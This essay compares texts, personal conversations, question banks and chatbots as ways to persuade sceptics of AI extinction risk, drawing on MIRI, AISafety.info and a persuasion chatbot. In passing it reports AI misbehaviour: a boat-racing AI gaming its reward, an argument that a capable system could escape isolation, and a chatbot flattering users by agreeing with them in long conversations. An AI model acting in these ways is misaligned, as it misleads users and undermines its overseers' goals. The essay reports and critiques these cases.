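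FRI's project was a hard test of individualised argument because nearly all the sceptics were confident forecasters, and many had already heard the case during the tournament. A newcomer with one mistaken idea about AI might change their view much more. The project also had no comparison group that spent the same hours reading a standard text, so we can't say whether a text would have done better or worse.

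Advocates who brief politicians often meet such newcomers. In 2025 ControlAI, a British campaign group, published an account of what it had learned from briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians about the danger. The account usefully describes how one group works, and some of the politicians have since publicly backed its campaign. But ControlAI was reporting on its own work, without a control group. Politicians who accept a briefing may already be more open to the argument than those who decline, and a politician can support the campaign without believing that extinction is likely.

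### Why a forecast is harder to answer

Someone who believes the American government destroyed the World Trade Center may say that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. That is true, but steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, so the towers could collapse without it melting. Both that person and the advocate trying to persuade them can look this up. If their belief rested on the jet fuel claim, they no longer have that reason to hold it.

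A sceptic may object that people will notice an AI's bad goals in time to correct them. An advocate can cite tests in which AIs behaved badly, but the sceptic can reply that people noticed the behaviour. What happens with much stronger systems depends on how far today's results carry over, and nobody can look that up. The experiments on the two shootings suggest that a lack of evidence matters even for conspiracy theories. Early on, when little evidence existed, the AI spent more time warning people against jumping to conclusions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which covers the assassination attempt on Trump, reports an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 1.15 and 0.79 in Costello and colleagues' original studies.

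A second difficulty is that people start from different estimates. Suppose both of FRI's groups accept the same piece of evidence and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The worried group should raise its estimate from 20 per cent to about 71, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.12 per cent to about 1.2. Both groups have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70. To go from 0.12 to 20 per cent, a sceptic would need almost eight independent pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds.

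The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare a conversation about AI with one about conspiracy theories. A believer who goes from 80 to 63 on the scale, about the average drop in the first conspiracy study, has cut their odds by a factor of about 2.3, if we treat the ratings as probabilities. Raising the odds of an AI catastrophe by the same factor would move one of FRI's sceptics from 0.12 per cent to 0.28, a change most surveys would miss. It would move someone at 11 per cent, the median starting estimate in the AI Impacts poll, to about 22. FRI's results therefore don't show that answering objections never works on this subject, because much of the public starts with estimates high enough for a good answer to make a visible difference.

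Some objections to AI risk are claims about the present rather than forecasts, such as that no serious scientist worries about extinction, or that an AI can only do what its programmers tell it to. The first is false, since many of the field's leading researchers have signed a statement about the risk. The boat-racing AI that circled for points is a simple counterexample to the second. These objections most resemble the ones Costello and colleagues' AI was able to answer, though someone who gives up either belief may still think extinction very unlikely.

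## What does each approach cost, and can they be combined?

Writing a text takes about as much work for a thousand readers as for a million, while someone who answers objections in person has to start again with each listener. Conversations can still be worth the effort if they persuade people more often than a text does, or if the listener has unusual influence. Using a chatbot removes most of the work but creates other problems.

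### Two hundred hours of work

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every reader is a sceptic with one main objection to the case for AI extinction risk. There are only five such objections, held by 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of readers. An advocate spends 200 hours writing a text that holds readers' attention long enough for three answers. If the text answers the three most common objections, it addresses the main objection of 80 per cent of readers. If it persuades 10 per cent of those readers, it changes 80 minds for every 1,000 people who read it.

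The advocate could instead spend the 200 hours on 200 one-hour conversations. In a conversation the advocate can answer any of the five objections, so suppose 20 per cent of listeners change their minds. That makes 40 people, as many as the text would persuade with 500 readers. With more than 500 readers, the text would persuade more people than the conversations.

Suppose a chatbot is as persuasive as the advocate and takes almost no labour once it is running. It will change more minds than the text, which changed 80, only if more than 400 of the same 1,000 people are willing to start a conversation with it.

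The table shows what happens to the comparison between text and personal conversation when one assumption changes.

| Change | Readers the text needs to match 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| All five objections are equally common | 667 |
| Readers' attention lasts for only one answer | 1,000 |
| The text changes 5% of those it reaches, not 10% | 1,000 |
| Conversations change 40% of listeners, not 20% | 1,000 |

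Each of these changes at most doubles the number of readers needed, but a real text may have fifty readers or a million, so the number of sceptical readers matters most here. An essay that circulates among people who already agree with it can have a huge readership and change very few minds.

The comparison between the text and the chatbot depends most on how many people we assume will start a conversation. It also depends on the success rate, and the HPV experiment showed that a chatbot may do no better than a good text. If the chatbot in the example changed only 10 per cent of its users' minds, more than 800 of the 1,000 people would have to talk to it for it to compete with the text.

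The example also gives every changed mind equal weight, but a campaigner would value some more than others. If the 200 conversations were with legislators, and one legislator's support were worth that of three ordinary readers, the conversations would achieve more than a text with 1,000 readers. They would still achieve less than a text with 100,000 readers, which would change 8,000 minds.

Real campaigns take much more than 200 hours. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) counted roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose main recent project was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Seven people working 2,000 hours a year could hold 14,000 one-hour conversations. At the invented success rates, those conversations would change 2,800 minds, and a text would need 35,000 sceptical readers to change as many. The book reached number seven on the *New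 York Times* nonfiction list, so that many sceptics may well have read it, although nobody knows how many of its buyers were sceptics. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it has earned.

MIRI has used both approaches. Its chief executive, president and governance researchers have held most of its meetings with policymakers, and some members of Congress told them that the book had influenced their thinking. If a legislator has already read the book, less of the meeting has to be spent on the basics.

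### Costs that hours do not measure

| | Fixed text | Personal conversation | Question bank | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Large if people choose to read it | One listener at a time | Large, but visitors must look for their question | Large, but visitors must start talking |
| Labour | Heavy at first, then light | The same for every listener | Heavy at first, then regular updates | Building the system and checking its answers |
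| Consistency | Everyone gets the same words | Depends on the speaker | Depends on the editors | Answers vary between users |
| Openness to criticism | High | Low without a transcript | High for each entry, lower for the whole | Low unless developers publish instructions and transcripts |
| Distortion when summarised | Qualifications disappear | A reply to one person looks like the main argument | One entry looks like the main argument | A reply to one person looks like the main argument |
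| Risk of manipulation | Selective evidence | Selective evidence and social pressure | Selective evidence | Selective evidence, on a large scale and with data about users |

Distortion prompted Yudkowsky's 2021 request about summaries, and it can also happen long after a conversation ends. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, gives an example in the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. People used to object that any competent laboratory would keep a powerful AI cut off from the outside world, with a few trusted employees as go-betweens. MIRI replied that a sufficiently capable system could escape even then. Laboratories now let their systems interact with the public and the internet, and Sabien complains that some people treat this as a failed prediction by MIRI. But MIRI was answering an objection, not forecasting what laboratories would do. A question bank reduces this kind of confusion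 because the objection appears next to the answer.

### Texts that come with answers

The book and its website are the clearest attempt to combine a standard text with answers to particular objections. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Introduction* that the book covers the whole core argument and stands on its own. Each chapter also has a web page that answers common questions and goes into more detail. They don't expect anyone to read all these pages from start to finish. They also invite readers to submit questions the pages don't cover, so one reader's unusual objection can lead to a public answer that later readers can use.

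Sabien used the website in this way when another commenter quoted Clara Collier's critical review of the book. Collier had argued that today's most advanced AIs train on text written by people, which encodes human values, and that this might count against MIRI's argument. Sabien referred readers to the web pages for three chapters, which he said had dealt with the point before she made it, though he thought the book itself answered her too. The website is convenient for a curious reader but less satisfactory for a reviewer, because a defender can always point to another page and the reviewer has to decide whether an answer there can make up for a gap in the book.

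In a comment on a review in Transformer, an AI newsletter, someone defending the book reasonably pointed out that 233 pages can't address everything. But extra pages don't settle every question. A review in Lawfare acknowledges the extensive online answers and still finds the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

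AISafety.info is organized around questions rather than a single text. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, runs it with a team of staff and volunteers. Visitors can choose a question with a written answer or type their own into a chatbot. The team aims to inform people about extinction risk, not to advocate a policy, and intends the answers to reflect the views of safety researchers in general. That makes the site less dependent on one author, but an answer meant to reflect a whole field may hide disagreements within it.

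AISafety.info had about 280 answers online when *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* announced the site. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, the team's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, reported about $100,000 in grants for writing fellowships. If the fellowships produced all 280 answers, each cost about $360, not counting volunteers' time. Hosting and updating the site also cost money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, a later appeal from the team, put its usual spending at about $12,000 a month and warned that "Stampy is about to die". By May 2026 the appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it sought. MIRI's middle estimate for its 2026 outreach spending was $3.2 million, about 22 times what AISafety.info usually spends in a year.

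Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped design in the mid-2010s, tried tailoring its explanations to what readers already knew. Editors marked the ideas a reader needed before starting a page. Readers of the guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, answered questions about their background and got a sequence of pages to match. An advocate could use the same method to tailor explanations to readers' objections.

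In the invented example, a site could ask readers which of the five objections they hold and show each reader only the matching answer. All 1,000 readers would get the answer they needed, so at the same 10 per cent success rate the site would change 100 minds instead of 80. The advocate would have to write two more answers, and the gain would disappear if a fifth of readers left when they saw the question. Every answer would stay public, so a critic could check all five, as with an ordinary essay.

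Lens Academy, which runs courses on AI risk, built an introductory course around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead of dozens of separate articles and videos. One participant wrote in *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals* that they liked being able to ask questions without leaving the course platform. But people who sign up for a course are already interested, so a course like this is better suited to teaching than to reaching sceptics.

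### Who uses the chatbots?

The chatbot on AISafety.info searches a collection of AI safety articles, has a language model summarize the relevant passages, and shows visitors the summary with links. The site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the model sometimes makes things up, so visitors should check the links when in doubt.

*Stampy chatbot usage recordings* describes what a reviewer working with the project saw in two months of screen recordings from the summer of 2024. Much of the early activity came from developers testing the system. Many other visitors scrolled briefly and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer asked a second question, and those who did almost always picked another suggestion. The reviewer found only a few sincere questions from people outside the field.

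Some of those questions were the kind a chatbot is meant to answer. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI that badly wanted to fulfil its objective would not simply change the objective, a question few introductory texts would put near the beginning. The reviewer thought the answers to these outsiders were satisfactory, but the system had technical faults. It once returned an error message when a visitor asked whether AI would kill everyone. When another visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?", it generated an answer, although the site already had one written by a person.

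These recordings are old and come from a test version of a small site, so they are a poor guide to how people would use a better chatbot today. But they suggest that offering individual answers is not enough to make people ask for them.

*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (Samin, 2025) describes a rival chatbot designed to persuade. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing people that AI is an existential risk.) Samin had been explaining the danger to people from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, working out from their questions what each of them was missing, and the chatbot is his attempt to automate this. It asks for the user's age and profession, partly to choose an explanation and partly to learn which arguments work for whom. Samin considered about a third of its answers "basically perfect".

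After replying, the chatbot asks how helpful the answer was, on a scale from "Not at all" (0) to "Completely changed my mind" (10). The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46, with a median of 5. Such scores can't show that users moved nearly halfway towards changing their minds completely, which is how Samin's organisations interpret them on the website AIGSI × AISGF. The question is about helpfulness, so someone who learned a lot but changed no opinion has no obvious number to choose. Nobody asked the users what they believed beforehand, and people who stop to rate an answer may differ from people who leave. A commenter suggested asking about 300 people the Existential Risk Observatory's question about likely causes of extinction before and after they use the chatbot. That would be a better test, especially with a control group.

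Finding an audience looks cheap by comparison. Samin's group reports on Manifund that Reddit advertisements explaining the risk cost about 10 cents a click, and that between 3 and 5 per cent of people who saw an advertisement clicked on it. The group acknowledges that it doesn't know the long-term effect on most people's beliefs. Clicks also don't measure how many people read the page or would have started a conversation, which an advocate needs to know to choose between a text and a chatbot.

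An advocate can also use both approaches. Suppose the 1,000 readers in the invented example see the text first, and a tenth of the 920 who remain unconvinced then try a chatbot that changes a fifth of its users' minds. The chatbot adds about 18 changed minds to the text's 80. If the advocate used only the chatbot and a tenth of the 1,000 people tried it, it would change only 20 minds. People who have just rejected the text may be harder to persuade, so 18 is probably too high, but even a few extra changed minds would cost very little. The author could also use the chatbot users' questions to decide which answers to add to the text.

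### Nielsen's doubts about arguments

Neither approach will achieve much if arguments do not change people's minds. The physicist Michael Nielsen believes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, but doubts that his reasons will persuade anyone. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he says that people in the debate change their minds about small points but rarely about large ones. He expects people whose first intuition is that the risk is tiny to be moved more by a change among their friends than by evidence. He says the same of people who start out worried.

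Nielsen doesn't think this makes them unreasonable. Physicists accepted that moving clocks run slow because many facts forced them to. He thinks the arguments for and against extinction risk are much weaker than that, so people fall back on the general feel of a position and on who else holds it. He offers three reasons why better arguments are hard to find:

1. The most direct way to make the case is to describe a detailed route to extinction, but a convincing description could help someone follow it.
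2. A strong enough argument will lead people to prevent the disaster.
3. If people can describe a route in detail, it does not require superhuman intelligence.

Publishing a detailed route can be dangerous, depending on the details. Working instructions for a weapon that anyone could build would be extremely dangerous to publish, but most objections don't require them. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away needs evidence about the speed of progress, and someone who expects AIs to have good goals needs evidence about training. Only someone who doubts that there is any way to kill everyone might ask for instructions. Chalmers and Barnett asked for clear premises, and an advocate can state precisely the premise that an AI could find a way to kill everyone without describing that way.

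Nielsen himself shows how to do this. He asks readers to set AI aside and imagine an all-knowing oracle, then asks whether it could name a cheap, simple recipe that would let a bright teenager destroy the world. If readers find that plausible, he asks whether a superintelligent AI could discover the recipe. Readers can disagree at either step, and nobody has to publish anything dangerous. The argument is less convincing than a worked-out recipe would be, but Nielsen accepts this drawback and calls the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

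A warning can persuade people even though a good one may prevent the disaster, because it can be conditional, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the warning is hard to judge afterwards. If governments halt AI development and everyone survives, people will disagree for decades about whether the danger was real. The remaining problem is that people can describe only routes to disaster that they could also take themselves, and these examples may mislead an audience. If an advocate tells a story in which an AI hacks into power stations, listeners may conclude that better computer security would remove the danger.

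Nielsen's claim that evidence rarely changes people's minds on large questions now looks too strong as a general rule, because conversations with AI have considerably shifted belief in conspiracy theories. But it fits the Forecasting Research Institute's project fairly well, since weeks of discussion barely changed either group's views. Nielsen was describing people who already had a view and friends who shared it, and a newcomer may have neither.

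If Nielsen is right about friends, the choice of messenger may matter as much as the choice between a text and a conversation. MIRI also has the impression that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem through channels they trust. In 2026 it planned to produce less new material and help other people use its existing material with their own audiences. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication work, which suggests it knew little about this when it published the book.

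### Should an AI make the case?

Skill at persuasion could help make an AI dangerous, so using AI to warn people can look hypocritical, or at least unwise. The practical worries are more serious than the charge of hypocrisy. That charge is weak because the argument concerns future systems much more capable than a chatbot on a campaign website, and a true argument is still true if a machine writes it.

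One commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* feared that AI would grow more persuasive whether or not its claims were true, and would poison public discussion. The same commenter wondered whether language models would be even better at persuading people that AI is no great risk. An experiment could answer that. If the same model did equally well on either side, its success would be little evidence of which side is right. Another commenter thought that if the debate became a contest between "debate-bots", safety advocates would lose to opponents with billions of dollars to spend. Samin's organisations are more confident, and say that their side wins when both sides get to present their arguments.

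Samin's team says it tried hard to make the chatbot use only correct and valid arguments. Outsiders can test its answers one at a time, but the team refused a request to publish the chatbot's instructions because others could use them for "low-integrity stuff". That may be a good reason, but it means critics can't see what the developers told the chatbot to do or how it adapts to a user's age and profession. Users can't be relied on to spot false claims either, as the British debate experiments showed.

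A chatbot can also push for more agreement than the advocate needs. One commenter told Samin's chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded and should stop. The chatbot kept arguing that all six were loaded. A human advocate would probably have noticed that someone who puts the risk at five in six already accepts every practical conclusion a campaigner could want. Samin also says that in long conversations the chatbot sometimes starts agreeing with users to please them, which would leave a sceptic more confident than before.

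AISafety.info has a more modest design, with links that let visitors read the sources. Samin sees this as a difference of purpose, since he wants a system that gives persuasive and valid replies to many different views. A persuasive chatbot could still be open in some of the same ways. Its developers could show users the best reply to each argument, publish conversations with users' permission, and let critics test the system before an advertising campaign sends thousands of people to it.
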